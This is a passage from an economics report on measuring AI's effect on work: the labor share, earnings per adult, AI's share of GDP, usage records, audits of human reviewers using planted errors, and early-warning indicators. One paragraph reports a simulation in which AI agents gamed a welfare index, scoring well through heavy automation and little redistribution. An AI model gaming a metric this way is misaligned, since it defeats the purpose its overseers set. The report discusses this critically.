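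The exact estimates deserve caution because they depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the unit of measurement. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars subtracts 6.9 from the logarithm, which makes it negative for the United States and could reverse the sign of the estimated effect on wages. Autor and Kausik also warn that if market power is lowering labor's share, wages should fall. Neither problem changes the basic arithmetic that labor's share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity. The latest data fit this pattern. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, labor's share fell as real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 1.0% and productivity rose by 2.1%.

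Labor's share of income can fall sharply without much reducing total labor income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labor share drops from 60% to 45%, but GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Total labor income is therefore 1.32 × 45 ÷ 60, or 99%, of what it would have been without AI if the share had stayed at 60%. But pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been, pay in other occupations is 34% higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

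### A record low, or a round trip?

The Bureau's series has fallen by about a fifth, from nearly two-thirds of income in the 1950s to 53%. Most of the decline is recent. S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. Other series are much flatter. The one Autor and Kausik use fell by only 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, or about 6% in total. Many models, including Korinek and colleagues', still start from a labor share of 60%.

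Economists get such different results because they have to decide what counts as income and who earned it. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argue that the record low is mostly a product of such choices. The main ones are:

- **Self-employment.** A plumber with her own business earns a mixture of pay and profit. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people pay themselves the average hourly compensation of employees and treats the rest as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that the part it assigns to capital grew from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half. Since the self-employed receive 6.7% of national income, this alone moved about 2 cents of every dollar from labor to capital.
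- **Housing.** National income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, about 3.6 cents of every dollar. Almost no one works to produce it, so including it lowers the labor share. The Bureau leaves it out. It also leaves out government and nonprofit organizations, where nearly all income is pay.
- **Depreciation.** Nearly 17 cents of every dollar goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. It counts as part of output but nobody can spend it. Subtracting it raises the labor share.
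- **Taxes.** Sales taxes, tariffs and corporate income taxes come to almost 10 cents, and in a gross measure they all fall on the non-labor side.

After subtracting depreciation and these taxes, DiSalvo and York find that employees' share of net income rose from about 69% in the late 1940s to 75% in the 1970s, then fell to 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026, which they call a round trip.

That description holds only if we ignore what self-employed people earn from their own work. Self-employed income fell from about 18% of net income in the 1940s to about 10% by 1970, mainly because farming declined. Many people who would once have run farms presumably became employees, so their earnings moved from an ambiguous category into the labor share without anyone's work becoming more valuable. If we count all self-employed income as labor income, labor's share falls from about 87% in the late 1940s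 to 77% now. That method overstates labor's share, but the share still falls under any fixed rule that treats most self-employed income as pay.

Tax law has also led business owners to report pay as profit. A 1986 reform made it more attractive to run a business whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to the switch to this form of business. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared) explains that the missing labor income is concentrated in fields such as medicine, finance and professional services, where the owner often does the work. A surgeon who takes $400,000 from her own practice as profit instead of salary lowers the labor share even if she treats just as many patients.

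The accounting treatment of software also affects labor's measured share. Suppose a company sells $100 million of services and pays $60 million in wages, including $10 million to programmers who write software for its own use. If accountants treat the software as an ordinary expense, the company's output is $100 million and its labor share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, as US national accountants now do, output is $110 million and the share is 54.5%. Executives' stock pay causes a different problem because the accounts generally record stock options as wages when the executive exercises them, which may be years after the work, and leave out any later gains on shares the executive keeps.

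Both the gross and net versions of labor's share are valid for judging how much income depends on work. If everyone worked 1% less, gross income would fall by about 0.5% and net income by nearly 0.7%. The net percentage is larger because machines would wear out at about the same rate as before. For detecting a change, it is important to keep to one definition and check that the trend also appears under others.

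There is no clear sign that AI caused the recent decline in labor's share. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by New York Fed economists, found that the share was 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The decline happened within industries and resembled those after earlier recessions. Capital's share of net income grew most in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

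The latest figures for labor's share are also provisional. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later cut it to 53.7%. That 0.4-point revision is more than half the decline reported between early 2026 and the third quarter.

### Counting people as well as dollars

A lawyer who earns $1 million adds as much to the labor share as twenty cooks who earn $50,000 each, so the share can stay high while most people stop earning. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, for example, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. An ever smaller group at the top can then earn ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to what a unit of capital earns. Forethought similarly suggests that a few star entertainers could keep the labor share from vanishing.

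An obvious remedy is to divide total earnings by the number of adults, including those who earn nothing:

earnings per adult = share of adults with earnings × average earnings of those who have any

US wages and salaries came to about $13.4 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $82,000 for each employed person but $48,000 for each person aged 16 or over in the survey population. Unlike average pay per worker, the per-person figure doesn't rise when low-paid workers leave employment. But a few very high earners can keep this average high, as they can the labor share. It should therefore be reported with a measure of how many people have earnings, such as the share of adults who earn more than some floor.

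Suppose a town has 100 adults and produces $5 million a year, of which $3 million goes to workers. At first, 60 people earn $50,000 each. Later, ten of them earn $240,000 each and the other 50 earn $12,000 each from odd jobs. Finally, those 50 stop working, and the remaining ten earn $300,000 each. The floor is $26,000, the threshold LISEP uses.

| | Labor share | Adults with earnings | Average pay of earners | Earnings per adult | Median adult's earnings | Adults above the floor |
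|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs | 60% | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 60% |
| Odd jobs | 60% | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | 10% |
| Exit | 60% | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 | $0 | 10% |

The labor share and earnings per adult never change. The employment-population ratio doesn't change when ordinary jobs become odd jobs, because one paid hour a week counts as employment. The share of adults above the floor falls from 60% to 10% at that point, before anyone has left work. Median earnings also change, but the median for all adults is unreliable because it drops to zero once half of them earn nothing. It works better for people aged 25 to 54, about four-fifths of whom have jobs.

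Any floor is arbitrary, and a worker whose earnings fall from $27,000 to $25,000 counts the same as one who loses all their earnings. An alternative is to cap each person's earnings at, say, $100,000 and then average them over everyone. In the example, this average falls from $30,000 to $16,000 and then to $10,000, so it reflects how much people have lost and not only how many have fallen below the floor.

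What we can detect also depends on the floor we choose. A floor that rises only with prices shows how many people can live by their work, but it would miss the future Restrepo describes, in which wages hold up and output grows much faster. Everyone could stay above $26,000 while their work shrank to a negligible part of the economy. To detect that, we need a floor that rises with output. US income in the second quarter of 2026 was about $117,000 a year per adult, which makes $26,000 about 22% of it. If output per adult doubled and wages didn't change, a floor fixed at 22% would rise to $52,000, and many people would fall below it.

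Tax and payroll records are the natural source for both measures, but they list only people who earn something. Including those who earn nothing requires a separate count of everyone living in the country, which is subject to the same errors in estimating migration as the household survey. The records also rarely show why someone earns nothing. A mother who leaves a $60,000 job to look after twins lowers the share of adults above the floor as much as a mother whose employer replaces her with software.

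## What can be measured besides jobs and wages?

Earnings records can't separate people whom AI replaced from people who stopped work for other reasons. Measuring how much work AI does, whether people still direct it, and what influence people have apart from their wages would help. Some of this data exists, but much of it comes from companies that sell AI. Falling prices can also make a huge expansion of AI look like a decline.

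### AI's share of GDP

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), proposes tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital. The labor share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher markups. If AI's share rose by about as much as labor's fell, AI would be a more plausible cause of the decline.

A Bank of Canada working paper shows how to calculate such a share. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine that all American data centers and AI labs stand on an island. The island imports electricity and human labor, sells AI services to the mainland, and trains new models, which count as investment. Its GDP in 2025, in billions of dollars, was

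AI GDP = 109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (human labor) = 250.7

That is about 0.8% of US GDP, up from $42 billion in 2023.

Most of these numbers are estimates built on other estimates. Korinek and McKelvey estimate how many hours the chips ran from their electricity use, then multiply by hourly rental prices to get $219 billion of computing. They assume half of it went into training and half into serving users, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. If the multiple were 2, AI GDP would be $306 billion.

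Actual sales suggest a much smaller sector. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at $72 billion in 2025, less than half of what Korinek and McKelvey assign to AI services in the United States alone. The gap is partly due to Korinek and McKelvey also counting free services, which they value by the computing they use. Counting only specialized AI vendors would miss a further $110 billion that Bontadini and colleagues estimate companies paid for AI features in ordinary software, such as an assistant in an office program.

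*Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) asks whether "digital labor" should count as a third factor of production, next to capital and human labor. The label could be useful, but in the national accounts AI's earnings go to the owners of the chips and models. The simplest way to include AI is therefore to split capital income into income from AI capital and income from other capital, so that these two shares and labor's share add up to 100%.

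Bontadini and colleagues use AI capital's share of income as one of their two main indicators of how far AI has spread. (The other is how fast AI gets cheaper.) In a competitive market, owners have to earn enough to cover their required return, wear and tear, and the fall in the equipment's price:

yearly income from AI capital = value of the capital × (required return + depreciation rate + yearly price fall relative to other goods)

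(The draft subtracts the price fall, but its definitions imply adding it.) Suppose a company requires an 8% return on $1 million of AI equipment, which loses 20% of its value a year to wear and 30% to falling prices. The company has to earn $580,000 a year from the equipment, of which only $80,000 is a return on its money. AI's gross share of income could therefore be large even if its owners kept little of it.

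AI's share is even harder to measure in national accounts when companies rent AI through the cloud. If an insurer runs AI on its own servers, the income from those servers counts as the insurer's capital income. If it pays a cloud provider $2 million instead, the payment counts as a purchased input, like paper, and the income appears in the provider's industry. The insurance industry then appears to use little AI, even if software handles many of its claims. If the provider is domestic, the understatement in insurance and the overstatement in the provider's industry roughly cancel in the national total. If the provider is foreign, the payment is an import, and AI's income counts toward another country's GDP.

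A 2025 revision of the international accounting rules covers some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the revision doesn't cover the most common arrangement, in which customers pay for each use.

### Ten times the work for less money

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If AI does ten times as much work at a thirteenth of the price, total spending on it falls by 23%.

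Take an insurer that handles a million claims a year. Clerks cost $10 per claim and AI costs $1.

| | Claims handled by AI | Spending on AI | Claims handled by clerks | Clerks' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | $100,000 | 900,000 | $9 million |
| Second year | 1,000,000 | $77,000 | 0 | $0 |

The clerks have lost all their work to AI, yet AI's contribution to GDP has fallen. The $9 million the insurer saved goes to its owners or customers, who spend it on other things. Within claims handling, however, AI's share of costs has risen from 1% to 100%. AI's share is therefore much more informative for a narrow activity than for the whole economy.

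The obvious remedy is to correct for falling prices, but estimates of the fall differ enormously. Spending on the computing that serves AI users grew about 2.4-fold in 2025 by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. The growth in the work AI did depends on the price index:

| Source of the price estimate | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |
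| Epoch AI | 92% (13-fold) | 31-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | 4-fold |

Korinek and McKelvey track the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance. Bontadini and colleagues divide the list prices of leading models by a capability score, on which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gets about 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. That makes GPT-5 15% better, but the score has no natural zero. If its designers had subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would get 30 and 50, and GPT-5 would be 67% better. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this problem by holding performance fixed, though two models that do equally well on a test may not be equally useful at work.

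Correcting for prices also creates a problem. In 2023 dollars, Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. That is roughly what the AI services of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but customers would have bought far fewer of them at those prices. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and offer their measure as a complement to GDP.

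Valuing AI's work at human wages would be a better way to judge whether AI is replacing people than valuing it at last year's AI prices. In the example, clerks would have charged $10 million for the claims that AI handles in the second year, while the insurer pays $77,000. The $10 million measures how much human work AI now does. In most real cases, such a figure is an upper limit, because people use cheap AI for many things they would never have paid a person to do.

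### Records of how people use AI

Usage records avoid the price problem because they show which tasks people give to AI. The best-known are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic on how people use its AI model, Claude. The Index sorts conversations into five patterns under two headings. In *automation*, the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes back corrections. In *augmentation*, the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or learns from it.

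In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified as automation about half of the use of its consumer service, Claude.ai, and 77% of the use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its API. Automation had narrowly overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai by then, but Anthropic (2026) reported in January that augmentation was ahead again. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, augmentation accounted for 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026.

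Automation fell sharply in the API data over the same period, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The fall may therefore not mean that businesses are using AI in ways that are better for workers. Anthropic (2026) explains in its March report that its programming tool, Claude Code, breaks a job into many small requests, which the Index labels as separate tasks. A design change in one product can thus move the indicator even if people delegate as much as before.

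People also move between products, and they delegate more in some products than in others. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Suppose automation makes up 47% of consumer use and 77% of business use. If business use grows from a fifth of the total to half, overall automation rises from 53% to 62%, even though neither group has changed its habits.

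The split is also weak evidence about jobs. A law firm whose lawyers work closely with AI and each handle twice as many cases may need half as many lawyers, yet all of its AI use would count as augmentation. A shop owner who automates her bookkeeping may previously have done it herself, so nobody loses work.

Claude's users are very different from the general population. The June report links usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. About 30% of these users work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. Drivers, cooks and builders are underrepresented. The survey leaves out people who rarely use Claude and everyone who uses only other companies' models.

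The most important omission is people who never use AI but are replaced by it. If a customer service agent loses her job to a chatbot, the records include her former employer as a user but not her. One of the survey's main findings, that people who delegate the most to Claude are the most optimistic about their pay and job security, therefore describes people who direct the AI, not those it replaces in this way. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%.

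Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what these data show. High usage impresses investors, while evidence that AI complements workers may reassure customers and regulators. The company chooses the categories, runs the classifier and decides what to publish. This conflict of interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and some of them are unflattering. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Outside research is also affected by the conflict. Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did the study of AI GDP in his other positions, at a university and a think tank.

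A statistical agency could reduce the problem by requiring all large AI companies to report usage under the same definitions, and by checking a sample of the records itself. Brookings' *Counting AI* sets out a plan for adding data on AI investment and use to US national statistics. Common definitions matter most, because a company that redesigns its own index can't easily prove that a change in the numbers is real and not a result of the redesign.

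### Do people still steer the work?

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, she may have lost control of her work, or she may be building things she couldn't have built alone. Measures of adoption would be the same in both cases, even with perfect usage data.

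The post suggests several ways to tell the difference, including formal measures of power, which roughly capture how many different goals a person could achieve from their current position. It warns that these measures can mislead, because someone with a remote control for the universe but no labels on the buttons might score high while having little real power.

A more practical test is whether people can predict what the system will do. The post contrasts an artist who can realize a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. Researchers could, for example, ask a loan manager to predict an AI system's decisions on 100 applications. If the system approves 90 of them, always guessing "approve" would be right 90 times, so the manager would have to do better than that to show any understanding.

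A person may be able to predict a system's decisions without being able to control them, so researchers would also need to test whether the manager can steer the system. For example, they could ask her to make it more lenient toward new businesses and then check whether its decisions change as she intended.

Asking people whether they feel in control is much cheaper but less reliable. In Anthropic's June survey, 68% of users said they learn more with AI and 57% said it makes their skills more valuable, but the report warns that skills can erode while people believe they are learning.

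The most promising test in the post checks whether human approvers do more than rubber-stamp AI decisions. An auditor secretly inserts decisions that a careful reviewer should reject and counts how many get through. The auditor also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error:

reviewer's score = share of planted errors caught − share of sound decisions rejected

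A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and rejects 5% of the sound decisions scores 75 points, the difference between the two rates. Someone who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero. The test needs a fair number of planted errors, because if reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

A commenter on the post adds that such tests mostly catch failures the auditor expected. They can also miss organizational failures, such as when a reviewer spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of legal liability, or reports it to a department that takes three months to respond.

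These tests would be useful soon, because AI output is growing faster than people can read it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that AI agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half of their work week. If output per employee doubled, reading it would take the whole week, and beyond that point employees could not check it all.

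Human involvement at the same company is hard to interpret. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occur because an agent is waiting for a person. People are still economically relevant there, since the work stops without them, but each delay also gives the company a reason to let agents continue alone. Planting errors in the agents' work would show whether people exercise good judgment when they respond or just click to approve.

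Good scores on tests of control wouldn't prove that many people matter, however. If one skilled engineer reliably controls ten thousand agents, human control is excellent, but nearly everyone else may be unnecessary. Any test of control should therefore include a count of the people who exercise it.

### Influence without wages

People who no longer earn wages could still have influence as owners, consumers, taxpayers or voters. Economic data can help measure this influence by showing where households get their income, who spends money, and what governments tax.

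**Household income.** In the US national accounts for 2024, pay and benefits from employers made up roughly three-fifths of personal income, government transfers such as pensions a little under a fifth, and interest, dividends and rent about a fifth. (Business owners' income and workers' social insurance contributions, which the accounts subtract, roughly cancel.) A shift from pay to transfers would make more people depend on political decisions for their living. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could even reverse the usual relationship between citizens and the state, with citizens needing the state more than it needs them.

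Pensioners are a counterexample, since they depend heavily on transfers, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and most of those workers expect to draw a pension one day. Pensioners also have a moral claim to what they paid in. None of this would protect a generation that had never been able to find work, so the political strength of today's pensioners is only weak evidence about how much political power such a generation would have.

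Owners are a stronger counterexample, because property gives them an income and a say in how companies behave. The total income from property doesn't show how many people have this protection, since a small group could receive nearly all of it. Counting the households that could live on their property income alone would be more informative.

**Consumer spending.** Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. Companies make what consumers will pay for, so ordinary people influence the economy without thinking about it. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, consumers' share of demand could fall, and more of the economy could serve AI companies' demand for chips and power plants.

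A falling consumption share doesn't prove that people are losing economic relevance. Household consumption is only about 40% of China's GDP, mainly because of high saving and investment, and the share was low long before modern AI. A high share isn't reassuring either if only a few people do the spending. The forecasting firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of American earners accounted for about 49% of consumer spending in mid-2025, but the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey gives the top *fifth* only about 39%. These estimates can't both be right, so for now nobody can use this indicator to detect a change of a few percentage points.

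**The tax base.** Individual income taxes brought in about half of US federal revenue in fiscal 2025, and payroll taxes about a third. Much of the income tax also falls on wages, although it covers dividends and other property income. This dependence on workers' taxes is central to Drago and Laine's essays on the "intelligence curse". Korinek and McKelvey warn that conventional data understate how fast AI is growing, which could leave finance ministries badly unprepared if AI erodes the wages they tax.

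Total revenue would be a poor warning sign. Suppose a government takes 30% of labor income and 20% of all other income. If labor's share of income falls from 53% to 45%, revenue drops only from 25.3% to 24.5% of national income, but the share of revenue that comes from work falls from 63% to 55%. That share is the better measure of the government's dependence on workers, though tax policy also affects it. A government that raised payroll taxes and cut corporate taxes would seem to depend more on its workers even if employers needed them less.

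The objection about pensioners and owners applies here too, since both can have influence whatever the government taxes. The tax base shows one reason for a government to care about its people. We would need evidence about the government's decisions to know whether it responds to them.

### Dashboards and single scores

A dashboard shows several indicators side by side, while a composite index combines them into one number. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard of indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, along with related news. It is aimed directly at gradual disempowerment, but the LessWrong post's objection applies to it, because AI's influence can grow without people losing theirs. A dashboard should therefore also track what people can still do.

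Composite indices are easier to communicate but can go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index that adjusts GDP per person for inequality and prices:

index = (1 − Gini coefficient) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer price index, relative to 2010

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Kandasamy reports that the index has lagged behind GDP in every G7 country, and that the gap widened after 2022, as generative AI spread.

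The formula makes such a gap almost inevitable. Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, and dividing it by consumer prices adjusts it again. If real GDP per person and prices both rise by 2% a year and inequality stays the same, the index doesn't change, even though people are getting richer. Kandasamy replies that the two adjustments cover different goods. That is a good reason to choose one price index over the other, but it doesn't justify using both.

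Kandasamy also expects the price adjustment to matter less than inequality, but the opposite seems true in the paper's US figures. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026 alone, which lowers the index by 20%. The widening gap after 2022 may therefore mostly reflect inflation in those years. Kandasamy suggests recalculating the index with a single price adjustment as a check, which would show whether it does.

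The choice of weights can be just as decisive. Imagine an index of economic relevance with three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | 2026 | 2031 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 25–54 with a job (%) | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Household income from work (%) | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Planted errors that human reviewers catch (%) | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| **Index with equal weights** | **70.0** | **68.0** | **−2.0** |
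| **Index with 60% on jobs and 20% on each of the others** | **74.0** | **74.4** | **+0.4** |

If the index weights its three parts equally, it shows people losing relevance, but if jobs get more than 56% of the weight and the other two parts share the rest equally, it shows them gaining relevance. No fact about the economy determines whether 50% or 60% is the correct weight for jobs, so a government that wanted good news could pick weights that produce it.

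An index becomes even less trustworthy once people have a reason to push it up. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability into a single measure of welfare meant to guide AI policy. In a simulation, AI agents learned to score well by combining a lot of automation with little redistribution, the opposite of what the index was supposed to encourage. Kandasamy concludes that the measure needs a separate minimum for redistribution, which implies that one number isn't enough.

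In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) keep their indicators of AI adoption, investment, robots, electricity and jobs separate because a combined index could hide differences among them. They also point out that comparable worldwide data don't yet exist on which tasks people delegate to AI and how often they overrule it, a gap that no weighting of the other indicators can fill.

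## Which set of indicators would give early warning?

Six indicators, read side by side, could reveal that an economy needs fewer of its people even while unemployment stays low:

- a yearly account of what has happened to everyone who lived in the country at a start date
- hours worked per adult
- the chance that someone outside the labor force starts a job, by age
- the share of adults who earn more than a floor
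- the labor share
- AI's share of the work in particular activities

Researchers already use versions of most of these indicators, but the combination is original to this report and untested. The yearly account matters most because people can't drop out of it.

### An account that nobody can leave

Statisticians would start by listing everyone resident in the country on one day, say January 1, 2027. Each year they would put every person on the list into exactly one of ten categories. People who die or move abroad stay on the list, so the ten shares add up to 100% of the original group.

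The table tracks an invented group of 1,000 people aged 25 to 54. The last column shows another group, which was also aged 25 to 54 when its account began five years earlier.

| | At the start | After five years | Earlier group after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 800 | 740 | 770 |
| Job search | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Study | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Care | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Retirement | 15 | 40 | 35 |
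| Illness | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Institution | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Emigration | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Death | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Not observed | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Sixty fewer people work after five years, yet the unemployment rate falls from 3.6% to 3.3%. Some of the 60 would have stopped working anyway as they aged. The earlier group lost 30 workers over the same ages, which leaves 30 unexplained.

Those 30 people are spread across several categories outside work, none of which grew by more than 5 people per 1,000 compared with the earlier group. An analyst who watched only disability claims or early retirement would see a change of half a percentage point and probably ignore it. The ordinary employment-population ratio would show a gap of 1.9 points between the two groups instead of 3.0, because it leaves out people who are in institutions, abroad, dead or missing from the data.

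The "not observed" row also shows how far off the employment rate could be. If all ten unobserved people work, the rate is 75.0%, and if none do, it is 74.0%. The same calculation gives 77.0% to 77.5% for the earlier group, so employment is between 2.0 and 3.5 points lower whatever the missing people are doing. Unlike a reweighted survey, the account needs no assumption about the people it missed, but the range becomes too wide to be useful if many people are unobserved. With 100 unobserved, it would be ten points wide.

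Many people fit two categories, such as students with Saturday jobs. The account should record each person's main activity and keep hours and earnings separately. It should also keep each person's history. A bookkeeper who goes from work to job search to retirement at 58 has probably had a different experience from one who retires straight from work, but both end up counted as retired.

A single group contains nobody who arrives later, so to detect missing entry, statisticians would need to start a new group every year and include teenagers. If they listed everyone aged 16 in January 2027, those people would be 22 in January 2033, and the account would show how many of the whole group worked, counting even those who had never looked for a job.

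The account still describes what happens to people, which isn't quite the same as how much human work the economy needs. If newcomers take the jobs of people who emigrate, employment in the original group falls even though the economy uses as much human work as before. This is one reason to include the other five indicators.

### What the other indicators add

Hours per adult are total hours worked divided by the number of adults, including newcomers and people who work no hours. If 60% of adults work an average of 34 hours a week, the figure is 20.4. If the average week shrinks to 30 hours, the employment-population ratio stays at 60%, but hours per adult fall to 18.

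The rate at which people outside the labor force move into jobs should fall early, since employers can slow hiring before they begin dismissing workers. It needs to be calculated separately for each age group because a 22-year-old and a 67-year-old outside the labor force have little in common.

The earnings floor, set to rise with output per adult, and the labor share can both register a loss while people still have jobs.

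AI's share of the work is the only one of the six indicators that measures AI directly, and it is the least developed. Spending on AI is a poor guide because prices are falling, so it is better to measure the work itself, for example as the percentage of insurance claims or customer calls that software handles without a person. Nobody collects these figures nationally. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI at all, and the share that say yes depends heavily on how the question is worded. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17% in November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about use "in any business function" instead of only in producing goods and services.

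Employers also don't know about all the AI their staff use. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warns that company reports alone may understate adoption for this reason.

A yes-or-no question about AI use can't measure how much work AI does, because a firm that drafts one email with AI counts as much as one that runs its whole call center with it. For their scenarios of AI's economic effects, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was relevant to 14% of the economy's tasks by mid-2026, and assume that people or firms used it for a tenth of the work within those tasks. That comes to 1.4% of all work, including work that people do with AI's help.

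### Five causes and their patterns

Recessions, ageing, low immigration and early retirement can also reduce the number of people at work. The table shows the pattern to expect from each acting alone. These patterns are predictions based on the earlier evidence and simple economics, and the real ones could differ.

| | Recession | Ageing | Lower immigration | Wealthy people retire early | AI replaces workers |
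|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, compared with an earlier group of the same ages | Fewer at work, more searching; mostly reverses | No change | Little change | More retired from about 55, mostly people with large assets | Fewer at work, more in several other categories; lasts |
| Hours per adult | Fall quickly, then recover | Fall slowly overall, steady at each age | Fall slightly, since most immigrants are of working age | Fall among older people | Fall and stay low |
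| Chance of starting a job from outside the labor force | Falls at most ages | Steady at each age | Steady or higher | Falls among older people, steady or higher among the young | Falls, probably first among the young |
| Adults above the earnings floor | Fewer | Fewer overall, steady at each age | Little change | Fewer among older people | Fewer, even where employment holds up |
| Labor share | Often falls in the recovery | Little change | Steady or higher | Steady or higher | Falls |
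| AI's share of the work | No clear change | May rise where staff are scarce | May rise where staff are scarce | May rise where staff are scarce | Rises most in activities that lose workers |

Ageing is the easiest to rule out, because comparing people of the same age removes most of its effect. The others are harder.

Job losses from a recession and from AI look alike for the first year or two. A recession should push more people into job search, but a rise in job search doesn't prove that the problem is temporary, because the loss of factory jobs to Chinese imports also raised local unemployment for at least a decade. Waiting to see whether jobs come back is the most reliable test but also the slowest. A recession and AI job losses can also happen at once, if companies use a downturn to reorganize around AI.

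Voluntary early retirement is difficult to tell apart from displacement by AI among people over 55, even with records of what people own and whether their employers replaced them. AI could also cause people to retire early without replacing them. For example, a 60-year-old engineer may retire because her shares in AI companies have tripled.

Low immigration and replacement by AI both produce slow job growth alongside low unemployment. A shortage of workers should raise pay and draw people in from outside the labor force, whereas replacement should do neither. But an employer who can't find staff may buy AI instead, in which case lower immigration started the process and employers still end up needing fewer people.

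Offshoring would be even harder to distinguish from AI, because companies moving office work to other countries would change the first five rows in much the same way. Only the measure of AI's share of the work separates the two, so its poor quality is a serious weakness in the set.

### How small a change could anyone see?

In a sample survey, the smallest change in an employment rate that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is

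smallest change = 1.96 × √(2 × design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people in the group each time, and p is the share who work. The design effect is the factor by which the survey's clustering and weighting increase the variance compared with a simple random sample. The formula includes a 2 because both the earlier and the later estimate contain sampling error.

In a CPS group of 1,500 people, of whom 75% work, the employment rate would have to change by 3.8 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error, assuming a design effect of 1.5. Each respondent represents about 3,500 people, so this group represents 5.25 million, and almost 200,000 of them could stop working before the change stood out.

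Even then, sampling error would hide a true fall of 3.8 points about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall, it has to be larger:

| People in the group | Population they represent | Smallest significant change | Fall with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.75 million | 6.6 points | 9.4 points |
| 1,500 | 5.25 million | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,000 | 21 million | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
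| 24,000 | 84 million | 0.9 point | 1.4 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes a sample with four times as many people. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is therefore better at detecting broad changes than the narrow ones that would probably come first, which it detects poorly. Goldschlag calls it inappropriate for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25.

Following the same people lets us detect much smaller changes, because most people who work one year also work the next. If the correlation between a person's status in the two years is 0.8, the smallest significant change for 1,500 people drops from 3.8 points to 1.7. Comparing one group's change with an earlier group's raises the threshold to about 2.4 points, because the earlier group's change has its own sampling error.

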